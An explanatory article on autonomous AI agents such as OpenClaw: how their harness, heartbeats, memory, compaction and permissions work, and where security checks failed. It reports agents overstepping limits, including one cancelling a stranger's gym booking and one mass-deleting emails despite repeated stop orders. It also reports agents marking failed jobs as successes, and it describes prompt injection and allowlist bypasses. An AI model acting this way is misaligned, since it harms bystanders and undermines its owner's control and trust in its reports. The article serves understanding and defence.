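# Autonomous AI agents that act unattended on messaging and financial platforms

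## What it means for an AI agent to act unattended

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so the model can request actions, see the results and request more. An action may be sending a message, deleting an email or buying a token. Since late 2025, many people have run these agents on their own computers, connected them to their chat accounts, mailboxes and sometimes wallets, and let them work without approving each step. The best-known software for this is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025.

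### Models, tool calls and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text to follow it. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then on examples of good answers, so its output is usually a sensible reply. On its own, it can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox. It also keeps no memory of earlier conversations and relies entirely on its training and the prompt.

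The software around the model, called the harness, writes the prompt and includes in it a list of tools, each with a name and a description. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, such as one to send a particular text to a particular person, the harness treats it as a tool call and carries it out.

*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the basic loop that OpenClaw and its rival Hermes Agent share. The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its tools, its skills (folders of instructions for particular tasks), stored notes about the user, and the conversation so far. If the prompt is too long for the model, the harness first has the model summarise the older messages. It then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a tool call or a reply. If the model returns a tool call,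 the harness executes it and gives the model the result, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a reply.

*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, describes an agent that watches a parent's inbox for school emails and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. The model requests the new mail, the harness fetches it, the model picks out the homework and requests a Telegram message, and the harness sends it. This job needs only two tool calls, but the agent's tools can do much more. When the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) asked his own installation to list its tools, the list included reading and writing files, controlling a web browser and running shell commands. A shell command can do nearly anything that the harness has permission to do on that machine.

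Mistakes can do more harm when an agent acts unattended. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that a text-only system that misunderstands a request returns a poor answer, while an agent that misunderstands the same request may delete data or send messages with the user's own privileges, even if no attacker is involved. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments, but the point follows from the agent's loop, which doesn't require a person to look at a tool call before the harness executes it.

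### Who starts, who approves, who can stop

An action is unattended when it has an effect outside the conversation and no person approved it beforehand. Approval normally has to come from the owner, who set the agent up and whose accounts or money it uses. Who starts an action and who can stop it in time affect the risk, but not whether the action is unattended. An owner who did not start an action may not know about it, and if nobody can stop the action, there is no chance to correct a mistake.

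| System | Who starts the action | Who approves it | Who can stop it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only replies | The user, who must carry it out personally | The user | The user, by doing nothing |
| Assistant that asks before acting | The user or a schedule | The owner, one action at a time | The owner, by refusing |
| Trading bot with fixed rules | A price or a clock that meets a rule | The owner, in advance, by setting the rule | The owner, if quicker than the next trade |
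| Agent that chooses and executes actions | The owner, a timer or anyone whose message gets through | Nobody, for the particular action | The owner, if watching and able to halt the program |

A chatbot may give bad investment advice, but a person still has to place the trade. An assistant that asks for approval before acting can run on the same model as an agent that doesn't. They differ in the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. When Willison tried Remote Control, a feature of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, in February 2026, he had to approve every new action, even though he had started it with an option meant to skip the permission prompts.

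A conventional trading bot is the closest comparison to an unattended agent, because it also places orders while its owner sleeps. Suppose a bot has one rule: sell if the price falls five per cent below the purchase price. The owner cannot know whether or when the bot will sell, but can work out beforehand what it will do at any price, so approving the rule amounts to approving the sale. An instruction to an agent, such as "protect my savings if things look bad", leaves the model to decide at the time what counts as bad, what to sell and how much. The difference is one of degree, because some trading programs have rules so complicated that their owners could not predict a single trade either. The less an owner can foresee what a rule will do, the less approving the rule counts as approving the trade.

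An agent also chooses how to pursue its goal, which is easy to overlook when the goal sounds harmless. In August 2026 TechSpot recalled the story of an Australian man who had asked his AI assistant, OpenClaw, to make a booking. According to the assistant's report to him, which Willison quotes, it found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It then tried cancelling the first person on the waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth place to third. By that account, the owner had asked for a place in a class but had not approved removing someone else from the queue.

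### Three borderline cases

An agent that runs a chat account acts unattended each time it answers a stranger's message. The stranger presumably wanted a reply, but has no authority over the account, so that wish is not approval. The owner may have told the agent during setup to "answer people who write to me", but that instruction covered sending replies and left their contents open. An out-of-office notice is different, because the owner wrote every word of it.

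Another of OpenClaw's examples falls between these two cases. A brother messages to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him. The owner has approved the recipient and the purpose but never sees the reply. If the agent opens the wrong receipt, the brother gets a wrong answer that no one has checked. It seems best to say that a person's approval covers only what they specified, and that whatever the model filled in beyond that is unattended.

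The same test applies to a trade made under a standing order given weeks ago. "Buy one unit of this token if it drops below 2,000 dollars" specifies the asset, the amount and the trigger, so the owner approved the purchase. An order to "buy when the market looks weak" leaves almost all of those choices to the agent. Time does not cancel an approval, but it makes the owner more likely to have forgotten the order or changed their mind.

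An agent still acts unattended if its owner watches everything and never intervenes. The owner is attending in the everyday sense, but watching an action doesn't amount to approving it. Silence could count as consent only if the harness held each action back for a known interval and the owner let the interval pass. Without that pause, the owner learns of an action only after it has happened.

Someone watching an agent may still be unable to stop it, as an accident in February 2026 showed. Summer Yue, whose account Willison reproduces, had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. From her phone, she wrote "Do not do that" at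 6:01 in the evening, then "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next two minutes, but the deletions went on until she ran to the computer. Standing orders can be lost in the same way, because an agent may hold them only as text in a prompt, whereas a conventional bot keeps its rules as code.

### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

Crypto agents built on ElizaOS, another open-source harness, had wallets and social-media accounts in late 2024, about a year before Steinberger published his first version.

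That first version was much simpler than an agent. Willison traced the project's names through the first line of its README, the file that introduces the code, and the changes to that line also show how the project's purpose changed. On 24 November 2025 the line read "Warelay — WhatsApp Relay CLI", describing a command-line tool for passing along WhatsApp messages. By the next day the tool could also reply automatically. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and on 19 December a "Personal AI Assistant". It was renamed Clawdbot on 4 January 2026. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised a trademark complaint, and Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later.

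OpenClaw also grew fastest during those weeks. On GitHub, which hosts the code, users can mark a project with a star. Willison noted over 114,000 stars around the end of January and 196,000 on 15 February, by which time 600 people had contributed code. Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), a page that charts the project's stars, showed 372,800 on 19 May. Adding a star takes one click and does not show that anyone has installed the program, so these numbers measure attention rather than use. A Super Bowl commercial in February promoted AI.com, whose founder described it as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name.

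In mid-February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but did not want to run one. He next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he thought would need a lot more thought about safety. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as promising that the company would continue to support the project.

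The foundation opened in mid-2026 as an American non-profit with the project's first full-time staff. OpenClaw's launch post, *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, describes it as a neutral body, a "Switzerland of AI". The post also names OpenAI as a major donor and states that Steinberger, now an OpenAI employee, still makes the technical decisions, so the foundation's neutrality depends partly on OpenAI's promise to leave the project independent. According to the post, Microsoft uses the code in Scout, a line of always-on agents for businesses, and Nvidia distributes it with its own models as NemoClaw.

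The foundation claims that 4.5 million new "claws" are created every week, but it does not define a claw or explain how it counts them. Three months at that rate would produce more than 58 million, which seems too many to be individual users. The figure may well include test installations and several agents per owner, so it does not give a firm count of running agents.

Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, after nearly seven weeks without a release. The project had previously shipped 106 releases in 230 days. The new version combined the work of 933 contributors and contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Much of the work made installation easier. The program now looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions that a new user already has, and people can finish the set-up by talking to the agent. Easier set-up extends ownership to people who are not comfortable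 with a command line.

Development has stayed fast since then. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), which collects the project's announcements, lists stable version 2026.11.3 and a test version of its successor, both on 10 November. Before the stable version, an agent could end its turn as though a job had succeeded even when a tool had failed. The new version reports the failure, which matters for unattended use because an owner who approves nothing in advance depends on such reports to find out what happened.

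### The other "claws"

Similar agents soon followed OpenClaw. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy began to speak of "Claws", and Willison adopted the word for the whole category of agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. Scheduling requires a machine that stays on, and Karpathy had bought a small desktop computer to experiment with. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its Cowork product that same month, but they ran only while the user's computer was awake and the application was open. Li and colleagues list 31 open-source projects of the OpenClaw type, including OpenClaw itself, and some are small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller.

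The strongest rival is Hermes Agent, which the New York laboratory Nous Research launched in February 2026. It connects to about 20 messaging services and writes new skills for itself after finishing a long task. An owner can also give it a goal. After each response, a second model judges whether the agent has reached the goal. If the model judges that it hasn't, the agent continues unless it has run out of turns. Star History's *NousResearch/hermes-agent* (2026) put the project at 258,400 stars on 29 October.

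By the spring of 2026, Hermes Agent had overtaken OpenClaw in daily tokens, the units of text that models process, on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The lead is only limited evidence of wider use. OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through it, which leaves out anyone who runs a model at home or pays a provider directly, and some users complain that Hermes Agent needs more tokens than OpenClaw.

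Two smaller projects compete mainly on simplicity. NanoClaw has a core of roughly 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to read, and runs in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Star History's *nanocoai/nanoclaw* (2026) recorded 31,100 stars on 1 November. ZeroClaw is a compact program that lets its owner swap components, and its developers advertise it as "fully autonomous". Star History's *zeroclaw-labs/zeroclaw* (2026) recorded 33,600 stars on 24 November.

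## How an agent keeps running and decides when to act

A language model does nothing between requests. OpenClaw and its rivals seem to be always on because an ordinary program keeps running and calls the model whenever something happens. The newsletter theagentstack, in *OpenClaw Architecture*, attributes the impression of a living assistant to "inputs + state + a loop", and OpenClaw's documentation supports this. Conventional code mostly determines when an agent acts, and what the agent then does depends on the text that the code gives the model.

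### From an incoming message to a reply

In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway stays running. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each computer runs one gateway, which holds all the connections to messaging services and is the only process that opens a WhatsApp session. The browser page, the command line and the desktop app connect to the gateway. A phone can also connect as a "node" and give the agent access to its camera or location.

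*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the software into layers for access, routing, business (the agent's work) and storage. A WhatsApp message first reaches the access layer, where a channel adapter, code written for one messaging service, converts it into a format that all services share. The rest of the program can then treat WhatsApp and Telegram messages alike.

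The routing layer checks whether the sender may use the agent, then picks an agent and a session. One gateway can serve several agents. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests using one agent, with calendar access, for the owner's private messages and another, with product documentation, for a team's support channel. A session is one continuing conversation with its own transcript. The gateway finds it by its key, which identifies the agent and the conversation. Each agent has a main session, and a group chat can have a separate one.

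The harness then builds the prompt from the session and loops through model and tool calls until the model produces a reply. The gateway sends the reply through the adapter, and the storage layer keeps the transcript and logs.

If the connection drops during a request, a program could send the same message twice. To prevent this, every request to send a message or run an agent must carry a unique label so the gateway can detect repeats. The gateway stores these labels only briefly, so they protect against a quick retry but not against a model that tries to send the same message again an hour later.

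### What wakes an agent

An incoming message, a heartbeat, a scheduled job or an event from another service can start an agent. When nobody has written, the gateway supplies the message itself. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, as of October 2026, says that the harness sends a fixed prompt "verbatim as the scheduled user message". The model receives this prompt where the owner's requests normally appear, and it responds as it would to the owner.

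By default, the heartbeat runs every 30 minutes, or every hour if the owner signs in with an Anthropic account instead of a paid API key. According to OpenClaw, it normally runs in the main session, so the model receives the whole current conversation, and it can check the inbox, calendar and notifications in a single turn. If nothing needs attention, the model returns the code word NO_REPLY and the harness sends nothing, so the owner may never notice most heartbeats.

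How much initiative the agent shows depends heavily on the wording of that prompt. In January 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the default prompt told the agent to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md, to "consider outstanding tasks" and to check on its human now and then during the day. By October, the default told it to follow a checklist if there was one, not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and otherwise to stay silent. OpenClaw notes that version 2.0 had also removed an experimental feature that extracted follow-ups from conversations and raised them at the next heartbeat. With these changes, the developers left owners to spell out more of what the agent should do instead of having the model guess, though a model can still misread the prompt.

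A heartbeat with a narrow purpose can pose little risk. In *OpenClaw my automation setup*, the developer KrauseFx describes an AI agent for travel whose heartbeat checks for upcoming trips, new bookings and details such as a gate number just before boarding, and posts them to a Telegram group. The agent reads only emails that he has labelled "Travel", through a read-only access token.

Scheduled jobs give more control over timing. According to OpenClaw, the scheduler runs inside the gateway, not the model, and keeps its jobs in a database so they survive a restart. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five kinds of schedule. A job can run once at a set time, at a fixed interval, or by a calendar rule such as every weekday at eight. It can also run when a command finishes, or when a long-running command prints new lines, such as errors in a log.

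An agent can create jobs itself. During a recurring job, it can also propose when the next check should take place, if the owner has set a minimum or maximum interval. The scheduler, which is code outside the model, enforces these limits by silently adjusting any proposal that falls outside them. The model can therefore decide when to act next, but only within the owner's limits.

Other services can wake the agent by sending a request to a webhook, a web address on the gateway. OpenClaw's *Automations* also describes a Gmail connection that wakes the agent when new mail arrives. A stranger can then wake the agent by sending an email, even if the owner has blocked strangers from the chat accounts.

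By late November 2026 OpenClaw had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that set-up now creates an ordinary job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider specifies another interval. The owner can edit or delete it, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when the job runs. The old heartbeat suppressed duplicate alerts and skipped a run if it had no way to reach the owner. The change removed both safeguards, so a converted heartbeat may repeat alerts, and it may run and act when it cannot deliver a report.

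### Three layers of memory

The model has no memory of its own, so an agent's memory is text that the harness stores and later puts back into a prompt.

The session transcript is the most complete layer. It holds the messages from both sides and the tool calls with their results, including the text of any email or web page the agent opened. The harness adds to it as the agent works and gives the model the current part at every turn. A later "incognito" option leaves the conversation out of the normal transcript. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* notes that the model provider still receives every message and tools can still write files.

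A new session starts with an empty transcript, but the harness loads a few text files from the agent's workspace (its working folder) into the prompt. AGENTS.md holds working instructions, SOUL.md describes the agent's character and tone, and MEMORY.md stores lasting facts and preferences. The owner can edit these files, and usually the agent can too. An agent that edits AGENTS.md changes the instructions for its next session.

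The remaining layer is a growing collection of notes, usually one file per day. Loading them all would soon fill the prompt, so the agent has a search tool that returns the passages closest to a query. A note affects the agent's behaviour only if the model runs a search that returns the relevant passage.

These layers can be inconsistent. A fact recorded only in a transcript is missing from the next session, even though the agent keeps its name, manner and access to accounts. A memory failure of this general kind contributed to an accidental transfer by Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a crypto wallet.

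### How compaction works and what it can lose

OpenClaw summarises older messages when a transcript nears the limit of the model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. It calls this compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the harness saves the summary in the transcript and keeps the recent messages word for word. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it.

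Compaction normally begins when the conversation fills three quarters of the context window, or earlier if needed to preserve the space reserved for the summary. For a model with a million-token window, the normal threshold is 750,000 tokens. The harness gives the summarising model at most 160,000 characters, about 40,000 tokens, in one request, so the summary of a conversation that long is based on roughly a twentieth of the text.

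The harness chooses that twentieth by fixed rules. Half the space goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's own older messages, each cut to 2,000 characters. A tenth goes to the oldest messages, and samples of the other messages fill the remaining space. The harness marks the gaps and tells the summarising model not to guess what is missing.

In Summer Yue's accident, a summary dropped her instruction not to touch her email. The current harness sets aside a quarter for the user's messages and keeps a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions. These measures make such a loss less likely but don't rule it out. If the required facts do not fit, the harness drops some of them, warns the user and continues. If an automatic summary times out, the harness may remove the older messages without a new summary, recording this only in the gateway's log. An unattended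 agent would then keep acting with less information, and its owner would not be notified.

OpenClaw can also have the agent save notes before compaction. In a turn that the owner does not see, the harness prompts the model to write anything of lasting value to that day's notes file. According to OpenClaw Playbook, a seller of guides to the software, this happens once per compaction and not at all if the workspace is read-only. In the current design, saving notes is optional and waits until the agent has delivered its reply, and a new message can cancel it. The model also has to select what will matter later, and it may leave out an instruction such as "Don't act until I tell you to" if that looks like a remark about the present task.

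A rule is safer from compaction in AGENTS.md than in the conversation, because the harness supplies that file separately. Yue's instruction would probably have survived there, but the model could still have ignored it.

### How an agent finds and loads a skill

Every skill folder contains a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header that gives the skill's name and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The instructions for a calendar skill, for example, might cover which command lists appointments, how to write a date and how to handle time zones. The folder may also contain scripts.

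The harness looks for these folders in several places, including the program's own collection and the agent's workspace, and has rules for which copy to use when two have the same name. It puts only each skill's name and description into the prompt. When a task seems to match a description, the model reads the full file as it would any other document, so an agent can have dozens of skills without including their full text in every prompt.

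A skill's description is important because the model may never open the skill if the description is vague, however good the instructions are. Once the model opens a skill, it uses the text as guidance on how to act, which is why a malicious skill can be so damaging. Skills have also become easier to add. Version 2026.8.2, the release after 2.0, lets a running gateway discover skill folders created after it started, according to OpenClaw's release notes.

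### A meeting moved overnight

Suppose an owner gives the heartbeat this checklist: "Look for urgent mail. If a colleague asks to move a meeting and the new time is free, agree and change the calendar." At two in the morning, a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's ten o'clock meeting could move to three. The owner is asleep and has left the heartbeat on its default setting, which lets it run at any hour. The table shows how the run proceeds under the current design, in which the heartbeat is an ordinary job.

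| Step | What happens | What remains stored |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | At 2:30 the job comes due, and the scheduler starts a run | The job and its schedule, in the gateway's database |
| Prompt | The harness combines the workspace files, the list of skills, the conversation so far, the checklist and the heartbeat's instruction | The instruction, as a new entry in the transcript |
| Mail | The model requests unread mail, and the harness fetches it | The request and the text of the email, in the transcript |
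| Calendar | The model opens the calendar skill and requests Thursday's appointments, which show that three o'clock is free | The skill's text and the appointments, in the transcript |
| Change | The model requests the new time, and the harness passes the change to the calendar service | The request and its result, in the transcript; the new time, in the calendar |
| Reply | The model writes an email that accepts the new time, and the harness sends it | The full email, in the transcript and in the mailbox's sent folder |
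| Report | The model writes one line for the owner, and the gateway sends it on Telegram | The line, in the transcript; the outcome and the delivery, in the job's history |

The owner approved the rule about meetings in advance but never saw the email, so the agent chose its wording unattended. Without a checklist, the model would normally have followed the default prompt by returning NO_REPLY and left the meeting alone.

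The calendar change and the emailed reply are separate operations. If the mail service fails after the calendar has accepted the new time, the owner will arrive at three and the colleague at ten. The model can respond to the error by trying again or warning the owner, but no code automatically restores the old appointment.

The model also decides whether to report what it did. If it returns NO_REPLY after sending the email, the owner wakes to a changed calendar with no explanation. The transcript would contain a full record of what happened, but the owner would have to think to check it.

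The next heartbeat, at three o'clock, runs in the same session by default, so the model has a record of its earlier reply. If the owner chooses to start each heartbeat in a fresh session, the model has no record of the earlier run unless the agent saved one, for example by updating the checklist. Without that record, the agent may write to the colleague a second time if the email still looks unanswered.

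### What frequent wake-ups cost

Model providers usually charge by the token, so a heartbeat costs money even when it finds nothing. OpenClaw's October documentation estimates about 100,000 tokens for a heartbeat that includes a full conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 for one in a fresh session. A heartbeat set for every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month.

| Setting | Tokens per run | Tokens per month | Cost at an assumed $1 per million tokens |
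|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, full history | 100,000 | 144 million | $144 |
| Every hour, full history | 100,000 | 72 million | $72 |
| Every 30 minutes, 8:00 to 22:00 only, full history | 100,000 | 84 million | $84 |
| Every 30 minutes, fresh session | 2,000 to 5,000 | 2.9 to 7.2 million | $3 to $7 |

The price of one dollar per million tokens is illustrative. The cost rises in proportion to the price, so at five dollars the first setting would cost $720 a month. A new session costs less than the estimate because it has little history, and many providers discount text they have processed recently. A run with several tool calls can cost more because the harness sends the model another prompt after each result.

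The cheapest settings leave out information that the agent may need. A fresh session omits the earlier conversation. A further option, "light context", also omits the workspace files, so unattended runs would not include rules that the owner wrote in AGENTS.md. Owners can save money more safely by restricting the hours when the agent runs, or by having new mail wake it instead of having it check repeatedly. If a checklist exists but is empty, the harness skips the run without calling the model.

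### What changed with version 2.0 and after

OpenClaw 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts from separate files into SQLite, a database kept in ordinary files on the owner's machine. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) identifies this version as release 2026.8.1. Help Net Security warns that an owner who returns to an older release must first restore the archived transcripts and will not see sessions created since the upgrade.

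The same version grouped all scheduled work under the name "Automations". A job's history now shows separately whether the job ran, whether its result reached anyone and whether the whole request succeeded. According to OpenClaw, a job that the gateway missed during a restart can run afterwards. This suits a daily summary better than a trade, because the price may have changed by then.

Version 2.0 also introduced shared cloud sessions, which OpenClaw's developers use to hand a colleague a task along with all the context the agent already has about it. Several people may then give instructions in one transcript.

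Version 2026.8.2 then fixed how agents handle competing or outdated instructions. The gateway now puts messages from people ahead of messages between sessions, so an owner's correction does not wait behind the agent's internal traffic. The harness also rejects a compaction summary that revives a task that a newer request has replaced, which could otherwise lead an agent to resume work its owner had called off.

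## What access agents are given and where limits are enforced

The agent that moved a meeting overnight could read its owner's mail, change the calendar and write to a colleague because the owner had granted it that access during set-up. The harm an agent can do depends on the access it has been given and on whether anything outside the model can stop a bad request.

### What an owner hands over

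In January 2026, OpenClaw could browse the web, shop, schedule appointments, read and write files, and send email for its owner, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Each ability depends on something the owner has connected.

| What the owner grants | What the agent can do in the owner's name | What is easy to overlook |
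|---|---|---|
| A chat account | Read conversations, answer people and write to contacts | On the owner's own account, recipients may not know that a program wrote the message |
| A mailbox | Search old mail, and send or delete messages | Many services send password-reset links by email, so a mailbox can open other accounts |
| Files | Read, change and delete documents | A folder may hold tax records or other people's data |
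| Shell commands | Run, install and remove programs | A command can reach files for which the agent has no separate tool |
| A signed-in browser | Act on any site where the owner is logged in, for example by placing an order | The site may not ask for the password again |
| API keys, codes that a program presents instead of a password | Use paid services and control accounts elsewhere | A key usually works for anyone who holds it until the owner revokes it |

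Shell commands and a signed-in browser give an agent the broadest access, because the owner cannot list in advance everything the agent could do with them. Changes to set-up have also made it easier to grant access without much thought. Since version 2.0, OpenClaw's first installation has started from what is already on the computer, including API keys, so a new owner may only have to accept a key they created long ago for another purpose.

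### Why usefulness and exposure grow together

OpenClaw's examples show how access expands. An agent that watches for school emails needs only one inbox and one Telegram chat. An agent that answers a brother's question about an iPad has to search years of mail and write to someone other than its owner. The second agent saves more work, but its access extends far beyond the one receipt it needs.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Anthropic would have rejected this a year earlier, but it reports that the access has made its developers more productive. It divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with the agents'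 capabilities.

An owner can therefore lose more money with a more reliable model. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one run out of 1,000, and each mistake costs $10. The expected loss is one cent per run. A new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, so the owner gives it access to a savings account, where each mistake costs $1,000. The expected loss rises to ten cents per run.

An agent can be useful without broad access. KrauseFx's travel agent does its job with read-only access to a small part of his mail. OpenClaw similarly advises starting with the smallest access that works and widening it with experience. Limiting access is easier for agents that report than for agents that act, because an owner can withhold permission to send email, but no mail provider offers a permission that allows only appropriate emails.

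### Written instructions and enforced limits

Suppose an owner does not want the agent to email a client called Martin. The owner could put "Do not email Martin" in AGENTS.md. The model normally follows a written instruction like this, but may misread it or give more weight to something else in the prompt. The owner could instead have the mail tool refuse any message to Martin's address. That is an enforced limit, because code outside the model applies it whatever the model outputs.

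An enforced limit blocks a forbidden action, such as sending an email, even when the model requests it, while a written instruction relies on the model to comply. Summer Yue's order to leave her mailbox alone was only a written instruction, and putting it in AGENTS.md would not have changed that. A mail permission that excluded archiving and deletion would have stopped the agent the first time it tried either.

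A program can enforce limits on addresses, amounts or folders, but it can't easily check whether a reply is tactful. Blocking Martin's address doesn't stop the agent from discussing his business with his assistant. Owners need written instructions for whatever code can't test.

A limit also has to be one that the model cannot change. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes limits that a model could change. OpenClaw gave some agents a tool for changing the program's configuration, and its developers kept a manual list of settings that the tool was not allowed to change. The program gained new settings faster than the developers extended the list. A manipulated model with access to the tool could therefore change rules about commands or network access, and the changes could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, the tool instead refuses every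 change that is not on a list of permitted changes.

In January 2026 the project then called Clawdbot advised owners to put "identity first", "scope next" and "model last". Owners should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assume that someone can manipulate the model. One way to do so is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a message or web page as an instruction from its owner. On this view, enforced limits on identity and scope must keep the damage small when the model's judgement fails.

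### Who can reach the agent

OpenClaw's default limits on who can talk to an agent are fairly strict. As of October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer a private message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. The sender gets through only after the owner approves the code. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* adds that a code expires after an hour and that each channel holds at most three pending requests, so strangers cannot flood the owner with them. In group chats, the agent responds only in groups on an allowlist (a list of permitted people or places), and usually only when someone mentions it.

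A few workplace channels, such as ClickClack, are exceptions and trust everyone in the workspace. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, but the ready-made container images listen more widely by default, and OpenClaw tells their users to add authentication. Counts of OpenClaw installations "exposed" to the internet may therefore include gateways that answer outside connections but still require a password. The dangerous case is a gateway that can be reached from outside without authentication, which OpenClaw's audit command treats as something to fix immediately.

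Pairing controls who may use the agent, but not what they may ask for. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent can direct it to use the same permissions. If an owner pairs a brother so that he can ask about the iPad, the brother can also ask about anything else in the mailbox. The owner can tell the agent to discuss only presents with him, but that limit is only a written instruction.

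An allowlist controls who can start the agent, but other people's words can still reach the model. When a permitted sender replies to or quotes somebody else's message, the harness includes the quoted text in the prompt by default, though a setting can filter it out. Email and web pages also bring in strangers' words, without requiring any pairing.

### What the agent can reach

OpenClaw is much more permissive about what the agent does once somebody has started it. The harness applies a tool policy, which lists the tools a given agent may use. A narrow policy might let the agent send messages but not access files. OpenClaw publishes a stricter configuration that removes the file, command and automation tools, and suggests that owners restore them one at a time.

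OpenClaw gives agents broad permissions by default. According to its *Exec approvals* in May 2026, the default setting for shell commands on the owner's computer was "YOLO", which runs them without an approval prompt. The project calls this "intentional UX" (a deliberate user-experience choice) and says it is not in itself a vulnerability. An agent with the messaging tool can also write across conversations and services unless the owner restricts it, so a request that arrives on Slack can lead to a message on WhatsApp.

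A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives programs a restricted view of the computer. When an owner turns it on, the agent's tools run inside the sandbox, while the gateway stays outside it on the host. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes this as an imperfect boundary that still "materially limits" access to files and processes "when the model does something dumb". Sandboxing does less to prevent a foolish email, because an agent that is allowed to send mail can do so from inside the sandbox.

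OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default according to the project's March 2026 security policy, and OpenClaw still described it as optional in version 2026.6.9. In October, after version 2.0, OpenClaw listed sandboxing as one way to harden an installation, but did not mention it among the defaults it called conservative.

Secrets, such as passwords and API keys, are mostly kept in files. OpenClaw lists their locations: WhatsApp credentials in one folder, model providers' keys in another, and a Telegram token in the configuration or its own file. The Cloud Security Alliance found that the program stored these credentials unencrypted and recommended using the operating system's keychain. OpenClaw's audit checks that other users of the computer cannot read the files. This gives little protection from the agent itself, because its commands normally run with the owner's permissions. An unsandboxed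 agent can generally open the files that hold its own keys and is restricted only by a written instruction not to do so.

| Control | Default | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | Same computer only; wider for container images | October 2026 |
| Private messages from strangers | Pairing code on most channels | October 2026 |
| Group chats | Allowlisted groups, usually with a mention | October 2026 |
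| Where the agent may send messages | Any connected conversation or service | October 2026 |
| Shell commands on the host | No approval prompt | May 2026 |
| Sandbox | Off | March 2026; still optional in version 2026.6.9 |
| Secrets | Mostly in files on the owner's computer | May 2026 |

The default settings protect the agent mainly by checking who sent a message. This makes it hard for a stranger to start the agent, but someone who passes the check faces few further limits unless the owner has added them. Security therefore depends heavily on whether the software identifies senders correctly.

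### Why checks on the sender's identity failed

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories, or formal notices of flaws, that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The channel layer, which connects the program to messaging services, had 35 of the 190 advisories in a February snapshot and 119 of the 470 by April. Only the gateway had more, with 121.

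The paper sorts the original 35, which affected 15 messaging services, by type.

| Class | Advisories | General cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed allowlists | 13 | The software recognised senders by details that they could change |
| Failed authentication of incoming requests | 10 | The software did not properly check that a request came from the messaging service |
| Leaks and injected content | 12 | The software wrote credentials to logs or passed unfiltered content to the model |

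Most messaging services give each account a permanent identifier, often a long number, and let the user choose a display name or handle, which they can later change or give up. In the 13 bypasses, OpenClaw accepted the changeable name as proof of identity, so an allowlist entry for "alice" could match anyone using that name, not just the person the owner meant.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's developers had treated matching by username on Telegram as a feature, with automated tests confirming that it worked. It was convenient because owners know their friends' names but not their account numbers. The fix removed the match by name and reversed the test's expected result. For Telegram, the developers also wrote a tool that looked up the permanent number for each username already on an owner's list, because the fix would otherwise have locked out legitimate contacts. Several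 channels still offer matching by name as an option, under a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

The same mistake recurred because contributors wrote each channel adapter separately, with no shared component to define what counts as an identity. The paper argues that one such component, written and checked once, would have prevented all 13 bypasses. This seems right for this class of bypass, although a mistake in a shared component would have affected every service at once.

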